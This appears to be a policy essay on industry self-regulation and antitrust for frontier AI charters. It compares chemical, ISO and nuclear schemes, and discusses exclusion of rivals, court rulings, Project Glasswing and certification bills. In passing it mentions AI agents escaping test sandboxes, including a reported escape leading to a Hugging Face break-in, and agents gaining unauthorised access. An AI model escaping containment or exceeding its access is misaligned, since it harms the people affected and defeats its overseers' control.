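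The change also let researchers compare members before and after 2005, using the trend at other chemical plants to estimate what would have happened anyway. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) used this approach in a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. The finished study (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

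Neither study rules out a small effect, and both report averages. The pollution result also changed before publication. In 2014, Li and colleagues cited an early draft of the emissions study as evidence that certification had reduced pollution, but the published version doesn't support that conclusion.

The results were probably disappointing partly because a company could be certified for having a management system and showing progress, without reaching any particular level of emissions. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, has the same limitation. Timing may also have mattered. By 2002, government rules covered 75% of the activities that Responsible Care had originally required, up from 13% in 1988, and checking that a company does what the law already requires may not change much.

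### The better record of ISO 14001

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, has used outside auditors from the start. Like the later version of Responsible Care, it certifies a company's management system and sets no limit on pollution, but its results look better.

Potoski and Prakash studied more than 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with environmental law. A well-run facility may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to obey the law, so they modelled the decision to join separately and adjusted for it when they compared compliance. If the managers who seek certificates are also more conscientious in ways that the model misses, the study will overstate the effect of certification.

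Research on emissions is mixed but mostly favourable. According to Vidovic and colleagues, the two most systematic studies, which used different methods, both found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. A third study found that emissions fell further the longer a facility stayed certified. A fourth found that certified companies were working on their management systems, but not necessarily reducing their emissions. Some early studies were more favourable, but they relied on questionnaires probably answered by the managers who had chosen to seek certification.

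Outside audits seem to work for ISO 14001 but not for Responsible Care, even though the chemical association modelled its certificates on ISO 14001 and let members earn both in a single audit. This may be because companies generally choose ISO 14001 for themselves, whereas Responsible Care imposed audits on companies that had joined years earlier under easier rules. An audit may help managers who want their system to work but do little for those who only want to keep their membership. In addition, the ISO 14001 studies measured the effect of the whole standard, while the Responsible Care studies measured only what auditors added to an existing programme.

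This is a reason for an AI charter to require audits from the beginning. Companies that would refuse an audit then have a reason not to join, and the operator doesn't have to impose audits later on members that never wanted them.

### Nuclear power and the regulator in the background

In 1979, an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania frightened the American public and reduced the value of electricity companies in general. In response, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Barnett and King quote its founding chairman as saying, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

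INPO inspected nuclear plants with teams that included staff from other electricity companies. It graded each plant, and the industry's own insurer considered the grades when setting premiums. These arrangements support one another. Experienced operators can recognise a badly run control room even when its paperwork is perfect, grades let executives compare their plants with others, and higher premiums give companies a financial reason to improve poor grades.

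INPO was also backed by a strict regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that could close plants. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice chose to show the agency its assessment of a member. The agency then inspected the member itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. INPO didn't need the power to close plants because its members knew it could go to the agency.

Joseph Rees, who wrote the best-known study of INPO, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Unlike the research on chemicals, his study examined one institution in detail and had no comparable group of non-members. Nuclear safety might also have improved because of new regulation or because Three Mile Island frightened managers into taking more care. INPO's effect is therefore the hardest to verify, although it is the most encouraging example for AI.

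### What the more successful schemes had in common

| Scheme | Who checked members | Who could punish them | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The members themselves, with voluntary peer reviews from 1996 | The trade association, which never expelled anyone for breaking the rules | Probably fewer accidents at first; no reduction in pollution |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Accredited outside auditors | Mainly the same association | No detectable further improvement |
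| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Certifiers, by refusing or withdrawing a certificate | Better legal compliance; lower emissions in several studies |
| INPO | Inspectors, including staff from other companies | The insurer, through premiums, and the federal regulator | Highly successful according to Rees, but without a comparison group |

Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which describes Andrew King's research, lists three features of effective programmes: campaigners or the threat of government regulation discipline the members, someone impartial checks compliance, and members have a forum for changing the rules. Responsible Care had the forum from the start, since its association held thousands of meetings a year, and it added impartial checks in 2005. But it lacked anyone with both good information about individual members and the power to punish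 them, which is why King and Lenox call for "informed outsiders".

The comparison suggests that outside audits are useful but may not be enough alone. It is weaker evidence that a strict regulator is essential, because only INPO clearly had one in this role, and INPO also differed from the other schemes in several other ways.

### Why AI may turn out differently

Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so it looks more like nuclear power than the chemical industry. A small group is easier to inspect, and each member has more to lose from an accident at another. But government regulation limited competition between electricity companies, so a nuclear operator could help another plant without losing many customers to it. INPO's peer inspections would be difficult to copy in frontier AI because developers compete directly for the same customers and staff, and using one another's employees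 as inspectors would expose trade secrets.

A charter's effects are also hard to measure when there are few developers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries, nearly all firms tend to join such a programme at the same time, leaving no comparison group. An AI charter could partly avoid this by introducing its audits in stages. Suppose six developers join and the operator randomly picks three to be audited in the first year. If three developers improve, luck alone would make them exactly the three audited ones only one time in 20. But if two audited developers and one other improve, the result means almost nothing, because luck alone would put at least two of the three improvers in the audited group half the time. With so few companies, only a very large and consistent effect would be detectable.

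AI also changes much faster than chemical production. Responsible Care announced outside certification three years before requiring it, and members then had up to three more years to complete their first audits. In 2026 alone, OpenAI paused training more than once, started rewriting its safety framework and overhauled the environments in which it trains models. A charter that moved at the chemical industry's pace would certify practices that developers had already abandoned. The study of how the 2005 certification rule affected emissions came out in 2019, and a similar delay in AI would bring the answer too late to help anyone decide whether to keep a charter.

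Measurement is the hardest difference to overcome. Researchers could test Responsible Care because the government made members and non-members report the same chemicals, though the researchers still had to adjust for toxicity, product and plant size. Some of the data was also poor. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Nobody collects a comparable public record of harm from AI models. Some of the worst possible harms have never happened, so a developer with a clean record may be careful or may only have been lucky.

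Counting reported incidents could make a safer developer look worse, because a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more unauthorised access than one that doesn't look. Similarly, chemical companies that measured their emissions carefully may have seemed dirtier than they were. To compare members with non-members, a charter's operator would need both groups to define incidents the same way, report how much activity they had monitored, and start reporting before the charter began.

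## How a voluntary standard can shut out rivals

Comparing a charter's members with non-members assumes that the non-members could have joined. Some may be just as careful as the members but unable to join because they couldn't afford the audit or a competitor refused to recommend them. A scheme can shut out a careful developer in four main ways, and the Lakeside Charter could include all four.

| Route | How it might look at Lakeside | Who it keeps out |
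|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Every Gold applicant pays for the same audit | Careful developers with little revenue |
| Control of admission | Two members must write letters | Careful developers that compete with members |
| Requirements fitted to the founders' methods | Gold developers must monitor every use of their models | Developers whose models run on other people's computers |
| Benefits reserved for members | Members hear first about new attacks | Any developer outside the charter |

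All of this can happen without bad intentions. The founders may write down what they already do because it's the only approach they have tested. Reserved benefits make the other three routes more harmful, since a developer loses little by being excluded from a standard that carries no benefits.

### The same audit for a small firm and a large one

Suppose two equally careful firms earn $50 million and $2 billion a year. An audit would cost either firm $4 million, and a badge is worth 2% of revenue. The small firm stays out because the badge would bring it only $1 million, while the large firm joins to gain $40 million. A hospital that took the badge as a sign of care would wrongly conclude that the small firm was less careful.

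The operator could charge each member 0.5% of its revenue and pay for the audits from the pool.

| | Value of the badge | Net result if each firm buys its own audit | Pooled fee | Net result with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | $1 million | −$3 million, so it stays out | $0.25 million | $0.75 million |
| Large firm | $40 million | $36 million | $10 million | $30 million |

Both firms now join, and their fees of $10.25 million cover the $8 million cost of two audits. But the large firm is $6 million worse off than when it bought its own audit, and it also loses the advantage of being the only firm with a badge. If large firms set the fees, they have little reason to choose the pool.

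If a second firm with revenue of $50 million joined the pool, total fees would come to $10.5 million but the three audits would cost $12 million, so the rate would have to rise to almost 0.6%. Firms that expect to fail might also apply anyway, since other members would pay for most of the audit. The operator could discourage some of them by charging a deposit and returning it to those that pass.

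A cheaper audit would also help. At $4 million, the badge is worth buying only for firms with revenue above $200 million. Brundage and colleagues expect the price of an AAL-2 audit to start at roughly $1 million, which would lower the break-even point to $50 million in revenue.

Embedded evaluation could cost far more. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* puts Anthropic's contract with Accenture at $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, which is four times the small firm's annual revenue. The article is an opinion piece against Amodei's proposals, and the contract may cover much more than a basic standard would need. Still, small developers would struggle if customers came to expect evaluation on that scale.

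### Why a founder might welcome a cost

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. The rule has to raise market prices by more than it raises those costs.

For example, a founder and its smaller rivals all sell a unit of AI service for $10. A new standard adds $0.50 to the founder's cost per unit and $2 to the rivals', because the rivals spread the compliance work over fewer customers. The rivals raise their prices, and the market price goes up by $1.50. If the founder's sales hold steady, it earns $1 more per unit after paying for compliance. It doesn't have to drive anyone out of business or lose money first, as it would if it cut its prices below cost to bankrupt a rival.

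A flat audit fee doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so it raises prices mainly if some rivals leave the market or never enter it.

The strategy can also backfire. If customers could switch to a supplier the standard didn't cover, the market price might rise by only $0.30, and the founder would lose $0.20 on every unit. Open models are the obvious alternative. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's estimate that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones in September 2026. A founder that wanted to raise rivals' costs would therefore want the standard to cover open models too.

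Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies the theory to embedded evaluators. It argues that Anthropic accepted evaluators itself and then asked governments to impose them on competitors, and that Anthropic's burden becomes an advantage only if governments agree. This is possible, but the theory requires rivals' costs to rise by more than Anthropic's, and Google can surely afford evaluators at least as easily as Anthropic can. The accusation would be much more convincing if the requirement also applied to smaller companies.

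### Why a profession may set the bar too high

Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, extended Akerlof's account of hidden quality to minimum standards. Removing the worst sellers can raise the price enough to bring good ones back into the market, so a standard can help everyone who remains. But Leland found that a profession may set its own minimum at the wrong level, and he thought it more likely to be too high than too low. Sellers profit from having fewer competitors, and they don't bear the loss to customers who can no longer buy.

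A small invented market illustrates the effect. Twelve developers can each serve one hospital. Four are poor (quality 2, cost 1), four are fair (quality 6, cost 3) and four are excellent (quality 10, cost 7). Hospitals can't tell them apart, so all contracts sell at one price. That price is 8 plus twice the average quality, minus 1.5 for each contract sold, because each additional hospital needs the product a little less.

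| Minimum standard | Who sells | Price | Developers' profit | Hospitals' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Poor and fair | 4 | 16 | 42 | 58 |
| Moderate | Fair and excellent | 12 | 56 | 42 | 98 |
| Strict | Excellent | 22 | 60 | 9 | 69 |

Without a standard, excellent developers can't cover their costs, so they stay out of the market. The moderate standard is best overall. The strict one leaves four hospitals with no supplier, but developers as a group earn slightly more from it. Excellent developers prefer it even more strongly because it raises their own profit from 20 to 60, so fair developers have reason to worry if excellent developers write the rules.

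This seems to contradict Fischer and Lyon, who found that an industry association would make its basic label too weak. The results differ because Leland's minimum works like a licence that every seller needs, while firms can sell without a basic label. Making the label stricter therefore doesn't create the same scarcity. Once most customers insist on a voluntary badge, it starts to resemble a licence, and the founders then have a reason to make it too strict.

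### Four Supreme Court rulings

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, as automatically illegal. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. The Supreme Court has applied this law to private clubs and standards bodies several times.

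The by-laws at issue in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) made it harder for members' competitors to join a news cooperative. The Associated Press had more than 1,200 member newspapers and could not sell its news to outsiders. Its board could admit a newspaper for free if it didn't compete with any member. But if a competing member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the members and had to make a payment that could exceed $1 million in New York. The Court found these by-laws illegal. The cooperative could still choose its members, but it could no longer consider whether an applicant competed with them. In the vouching rule, that amounts to removing c, the business a sponsor fears losing to the applicant. Lakeside's letters would be open to a similar challenge if members agreed to withhold them from competitors.

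*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows how one volunteer with a commercial interest can misuse a standard. The society wrote a widely used safety code for boilers. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. Hydrolevel sold a competing device with a time delay and had won over an important customer. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the part of the code covering these devices. He, his colleagues and the subcommittee's chairman planned a question about time delays, and the chairman then drafted the answer. The answer, sent on the society's letterhead, implied that devices with time delays were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it against Hydrolevel. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had not approved the scheme and gained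 nothing from it.

This ruling gives the operator of an AI charter a financial reason to watch its own committees. The operator should not, for instance, let an engineer from a founding company decide whether a rival's new safeguard satisfies the Gold requirements.

A vote that follows a charter's rules can still be unlawful. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the National Fire Protection Association was due to vote on allowing plastic tubing for wires in buildings under its electrical code. Without breaking the association's rules, makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded Indian Head, which made plastic tubing, $3.8 million in damages, before tripling. Allied Tube argued that it had a right to try to influence the code because many governments adopted it as law. The Supreme Court rejected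 this defence because the association was a private body whose voters included people with a financial interest in the outcome. It accepted that private standards can help customers when they are based on expert judgement and the procedure for setting them prevents bias from such interests.

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) makes it harder for a company to challenge its exclusion from a group. A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops expelled one of them without a hearing. The shop could still buy from the cooperative's warehouse but lost its share of the profits. The Court decided that the lack of a hearing didn't make the expulsion automatically illegal. To prove that an expulsion is automatically illegal, the excluded firm has to show that the group has market power or exclusive access to something firms need in order to compete.

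A company expelled from the White House accord would probably have a weak case under that test, since being outside the accord does no obvious harm. The case would be stronger if the company were expelled from a charter whose badge most hospitals required. The law therefore protects outsiders least when a charter is new, even though its rules are easiest to change then.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing in April 2026, after its model Claude Mythos found thousands of security flaws in widely used software. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike, on condition that they used it only to find and fix flaws. Glasswing is the clearest current example in AI of a valuable benefit that only members receive, although it isn't a safety charter, because members make no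 promises about their own AI models.

In an article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Madhavi Singh argues that Glasswing could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. Google can use Mythos to secure its browser while makers of competing browsers can't, so their products may be easier to attack once similar models become widely available. Smaller security firms are at the same disadvantage against CrowdStrike. Singh also worries that so many powerful companies are sharing technical information privately, and that their "best practices" could become standards that exclude others. It is unclear how companies were chosen as operators of critical infrastructure, a group that did not include Meta, Oracle or OpenAI.

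Section 1 applies only to agreements, and Singh refers to a collective decision to exclude outsiders without offering evidence that the members made one. If Anthropic picked the members itself, Glasswing looks more like a supplier choosing its customers, which American law usually allows. A challenger might also have to show that Mythos was essential for competing, which would become harder as other developers built models with similar abilities.

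The security argument for limiting access to the model is strong, since a model that finds flaws can also help attackers, but it is a weaker argument for keeping the findings from competitors. Anthropic could run Mythos on a rival browser's code and send the results confidentially to the browser's maker. Glasswing may already do something similar for some outsiders. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, which sells technology services, people who maintain open-source software can apply for access through a separate programme.

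Singh suggests that the companies ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department gives its view of a proposed collaboration. The department issued several quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic to companies cooperating on medical supplies. A letter could limit how long the exclusive access lasts and what information members exchange. Later enforcement would still be possible, but much less likely.

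### Objections from open-model developers and Cohere

A standard can exclude a way of releasing a model as well as a particular company. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor how people use it or cut off someone who misuses it. A standard that requires both would suit companies that sell access through their own servers, as SAFA's founders mostly do.

Such a requirement might reflect a real danger, or just the founders' habits. One way to find out is to specify the safety result and let developers choose how to reach it. For instance, the standard could require that a model give attackers no significant help with biological weapons, even after they tamper with it. An open-weight developer might pass by removing the dangerous knowledge before release. If no open-weight model could pass, the standard would still exclude them all, but for a safety reason.

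In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and others backed a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Quartz (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI added their names within days and Anthropic did not. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". All three of SAFA's founders have therefore defended open weights to some degree. An outright ban seems unlikely, but a strict monitoring rule could have nearly the same effect.

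Cohere signed the letter too. Its co-founder Nick Frosst wrote that the technology should be controlled by the people who use it, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*.

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, supports his accusation of a "cartel" with the history of credit-rating agencies. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he writes that the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three agencies a special status in 1975 and never published criteria for earning it. He says only three agencies still had that status 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

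The economist Lawrence White has pointed out, however, that the commission admitted four more agencies over those years, and that mergers then reduced the number to three again. The comparison is still useful because secret criteria made entry slow and uncertain, and the agencies took their fees from the companies they rated. It also shows that putting a government in charge doesn't guarantee open admission.

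Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticises, so he has a commercial interest as well. His objection doesn't extend to every shared promise, since BetaKit includes Cohere among the companies that agreed to the Paris call.

Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, takes a more moderate view. He told Tom's Hardware that many of the leading companies' safety concerns are sincere, but that cheaper models threaten their position. A company can support a rule out of both sincere concern and self-interest, so evidence of one motive doesn't disprove the other.

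### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Leading developers face a different legal risk if they agree to slow down. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) over an alleged agreement to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they present these statements as proof that the companies knew the risk and went ahead.

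If the four leading companies slow down and nobody else does, customers wait longer for better models, but smaller developers have time to catch up. A complaint about such a slowdown is therefore nearly the opposite of a complaint about exclusion. The slowdown would shut out rivals only if it also applied to them, for example through a law or a requirement for a certification badge.

Current and former antitrust officials mostly doubt that the companies need a waiver. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that existing law permits genuine cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, then in charge of the division, offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern.

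In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued a statement that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats, as opposed to prices or business plans. This is a precedent for some cooperation between AI developers. A warning about a new way around safety filters fits that description well, but an agreement about when to release models doesn't, because release dates are part of how developers compete.

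The U.S. antitrust agencies published general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them on 11 December 2024 (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2026). They began an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

SAFA's founders may not have lost much from the end of the old guidelines. The general safety zone covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly have more than that between them. Small developers probably lost more. The investment firm a16z (2026) argues that unclear rules can make start-ups abandon lawful cooperation, since even an investigation that clears them is expensive. a16z has an interest in this argument because it invests in start-ups, but the point follows from the same arithmetic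 as the audit example.

Legal uncertainty may have limited how far OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated in 2025, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. When the companies tested each other's models, they used only ones that were already public. Antitrust worries could explain this, but so could a wish to keep unreleased products secret from a competitor.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

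Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would create an exemption. Their main concern was distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Schiff's office explains in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) that developers are the first to notice these attacks but hesitate to coordinate a response with competitors.

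The text of U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) goes well beyond distillation. It protects two kinds of conduct:

- Companies could share information or assistance to deal with a listed security risk, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control over a system.
- Companies could agree to delay or limit AI development or release in order to reduce such a risk, provided they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

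Either way, all but an insubstantial part of the purpose would have to be safety. A company that was sued would have to prove that it met this requirement. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction against conduct likely to increase security risks overall.

Just Security supports the bill because it would give useful cooperation a firm legal basis. Agency guidelines would do this less effectively because they wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the one filed in September.

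The bill's section on agreed delays has gaps that could hurt rivals. The protection for sharing information explicitly excludes boycotts and dividing up markets, but the section on agreed delays has no such exclusion. It also doesn't limit the agreements to the companies' own models. Two cloud providers might agree not to host a start-up's model and then claim the exemption. They would still have to prove their purpose, and a court might read the law more narrowly, but the start-up would face a long and expensive case.

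The start-up might not even know about the agreement. The companies would need to notify the Justice Department but not wait for approval, and the department would have to keep the notice secret. Secrecy makes sense for details that would help an attacker, but the names of the companies and the kind of restriction could usually be public without that risk.

The bill would do little to protect SAFA's decisions about whom to admit. If SAFA's founders refused to admit a competitor, the rulings on the Associated Press and Northwest Wholesale Stationers would still apply.

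### The companies' reply

Amodei answered the accusation of protectionism in a post on X, writing that Anthropic tries to propose measures that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. The California law it supported exempts smaller companies altogether. Anthropic has advocated stricter testing for frontier models than for others, and its preferred way of pacing AI development would slow only the very best models. Amodei also argued that fair institutions can spread power more widely, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

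Exempting small firms is a good answer to the claim that they would pay for expensive tests, but it doesn't give them a badge. In the audit example, the firm with revenue of $50 million would pay nothing, but it would also go without the $1 million that a badge would bring. A simpler audit for less dangerous models would help it more. If that audit cost $500,000, the firm would come out $500,000 ahead.

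The reply also depends on whether the threshold is fixed or moves with the frontier. A threshold fixed at the level of today's best models would apply to open-weight developers in a little over four months, if Mozilla's estimate of their lag still holds. A moving threshold would not apply to them until they caught up. Amodei seems to favour something like the moving threshold for pacing, and he supports testing open-weight models when they get close to the frontier.

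A moving threshold is better for competition but can be worse for safety. A model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a rival releases a more capable one. A fixed threshold is easier to defend for dangers like this, even though it will eventually cover smaller companies. The scheme could then use pooled fees to help those companies pay for the audit.

### Measured and predicted exclusion

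Some cases of exclusion are well documented in court records. Indian Head, for example, lost sales because of a rigged vote. But cases reach the Supreme Court because something unusual happened, so they don't show how often standards shut out careful firms.

Studies of whole markets provide better evidence, though the best ones concern rules with legal force. *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (Blair and Chung, 2019) compared neighbouring areas on either side of American state borders and found that licensing reduced the number of people working in an occupation by 17% to 27% on average. A voluntary badge would probably have a smaller effect, because people without it can still work.

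A fall in the number of suppliers doesn't prove that a rule kept out good ones. After the United States began inspecting the auditors of public companies in the early 2000s, more than 600 small auditors left the market. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that those who left had been worse on average than those who stayed, and that their clients got better audits afterwards. The quality data suggest that inspections were screening out poor auditors, whereas the size of the departing firms alone would have suggested only that incumbents gained from regulation.

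No comparable measurement exists for AI. Singh doesn't identify a browser or security firm that lost customers because of Glasswing, and the warnings about embedded evaluators and pacing are forecasts. The case for an antitrust exemption has the same weakness, because it rests mostly on collaborations that might have happened.

Glasswing would be the easiest to study. Researchers could compare how quickly members and similar outsiders fixed serious flaws before and after April 2026, and check whether customers moved from the outsiders to the members. If the members gained an advantage in both speed and customers, that would be the first measured evidence that an AI safety scheme excluded rivals.

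## When a voluntary standard becomes a legal requirement

A developer that can't get a badge loses some customers but can still sell to the rest. Once the law uses the badge as a criterion, the same developer may lose legal protection, public contracts or even permission to operate. Rules that a charter's founders wrote for themselves can then bind companies that never agreed to them.

### How a promise gains legal force

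Legislators can copy a voluntary practice into a statute. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, and in 2025 California's SB 53 made publication compulsory for certain developers. The law also requires them to report some serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The White House accord suggests that legislators could codify its terms too.

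A regulator can accept adherence to a voluntary standard as proof that a company complies with a broader law. The law might require only "adequate" protection against misuse and leave the details to a code that companies may sign. Signing stays optional, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that its protection is adequate.

A court can use a voluntary standard to decide what counts as reasonable care. Suppose most frontier developers have promised to block outside network access during tests, and one developer's agents escape through an open connection. A victim's lawyer can ask why that developer did less than its competitors, even if it never made the promise itself. But a developer that follows common practice can still be held liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges that sank in a storm because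 its tugs lacked working radios, even though most tug owners didn't supply them.

Courts can quickly adopt private texts as law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of the American Law Institute, a private body that in 1964 published a rule making sellers liable for defective products however careful they had been. Most states recognised the rule as law within a few years.

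Finally, a government can require certification from its suppliers without regulating anyone else. This could become important in the United States if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, a pending bill that would stop states from imposing some new duties on developers but would not restrict state purchasing rules. For example, a state barred from requiring developers to hire an auditor could still refuse to buy from developers that hadn't hired one.

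### A plan for licensed private regulators

Ball's paper proposes a way to give certification legal value without making it compulsory. It would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private certifying bodies. They must have technical and legal expertise and be independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies and apply for a certificate under the safety and security standards it publishes.
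3. The body audits the developer once a year.
4. While the developer holds the certificate, nobody can sue it in tort (the law of wrongful injury) for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The body can also withdraw the protection if the developer breaks its standards.
6. The commission reviews each body regularly and can revoke its licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations.

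The safe harbour in step 4 has limits. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to break into a hospital, the hospital could sue the criminal but usually not the developer. The hospital could sue the developer if the developer's own agents escaped from a test and broke in, so the safe harbour would not have protected OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would also still apply.

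Ball defends the safe harbour by comparing AI to electricity. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer uses its electricity to commit a crime. He also fears that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first real safety standards, and that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months.

The comparison with electricity is weaker for developers that sell access through their own servers. A power company can't see what its customers use the current for, but these developers can monitor requests and refuse dangerous ones. Ball himself lists this monitoring among the safeguards for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. It seems reasonable to expect more from a company that can prevent misuse.

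He also offers softer versions of the safe harbour. It could cover only incidents below a certain size, for example $500 million in property damage. Alternatively, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise. That version would weaken the incentive to join but leave victims a way to expose a poor audit.

The full safe harbour would appeal most to developers whose models are easiest to misuse. Suppose a certificate costs $10 million a year. Harbour, the invented company that summarises patient notes, expects misuse claims of $1 million a year, so it stays out. Summit, whose model can break into computer systems, expects claims of $50 million a year, so it joins. The plan would therefore bring the more dangerous model under an annual audit, but the public would give up most of its right to sue over that model. The exchange is worthwhile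 only if the audits prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits did.

### Would certifying bodies compete to be lenient?

Ball wants the commission to license several bodies. They could compete on cost, try different methods and serve different parts of the industry, perhaps with one specialising in open-weight models. A start-up that one body refused could apply to another, but developers would also be tempted to seek out the most lenient one.

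His safeguard against lax certification bodies is that if the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer it certified loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives careful developers a reason to avoid bodies with a reputation for leniency.

Whether this works depends on how likely a body is to lose its licence and how long the protection then lapses. Suppose protection is worth $100 million a year to a developer. Using a strict body costs the developer $10 million a year, and that body has a 1% chance of losing its licence. Using a lenient body costs $4 million a year, but that body has a higher chance of losing its licence.

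| Lenient body's chance of losing its licence | Time without protection | Expected cost with the strict body | Expected cost with the lenient body | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One year | $11 million | $14 million | Strict |
| 5% | One year | $11 million | $9 million | Lenient |
| 10% | Three months | $10.25 million | $6.5 million | Lenient |

The commission might hesitate to revoke a certifying body's licence, as in the second row. If one lenient body had certified all the largest developers, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. Revocation therefore becomes a weaker safeguard as lenient certification spreads. The members of a small club have a similar reason not to expel one another.

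Ball admits that revocation is a "blunt instrument" but doesn't specify how soon a developer could move to another body afterwards. If it could move within three months, it would risk little by starting with a lenient body. A compulsory year without protection would fix this but would be harsh on a careful developer that had chosen its body in good faith.

Ball doesn't want the commission to have broad authority to write rules, because he worries about political interference. With such limited powers, the commission might struggle to call it negligence if a body published an easy standard and enforced it honestly. The regular licence reviews would therefore need to cover how demanding the standard is, as well as how well the body enforces it.

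### California regulates the auditors

California has enacted part of this idea, but with less protection for developers. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 requires auditors who check whether AI systems comply with Californian law to register with the state from January 2029. These auditors can't audit their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had major responsibility at the audited company for the matter under audit.

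SB 813 adds a voluntary tier for auditors, with a state credential for those that qualify as independent verification organisations (IVOs). On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to meet some of the two laws' deadlines about a year early. His order also raises the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier companies.

Neither law requires developers to get an audit. Under one of them, an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm, but it offers much less protection than Ball's full safe harbour. A developer without an audit can still do business and defend itself with other evidence of care.

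The two laws also give existing private standards more influence. When auditors register, they must supply a procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization. A developer could therefore be audited against a standard it neither helped write nor chose to adopt.

### What signing the EU code gains a company

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet those duties. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting about a thousand participants, including developers. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for providers of models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes models trained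 with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

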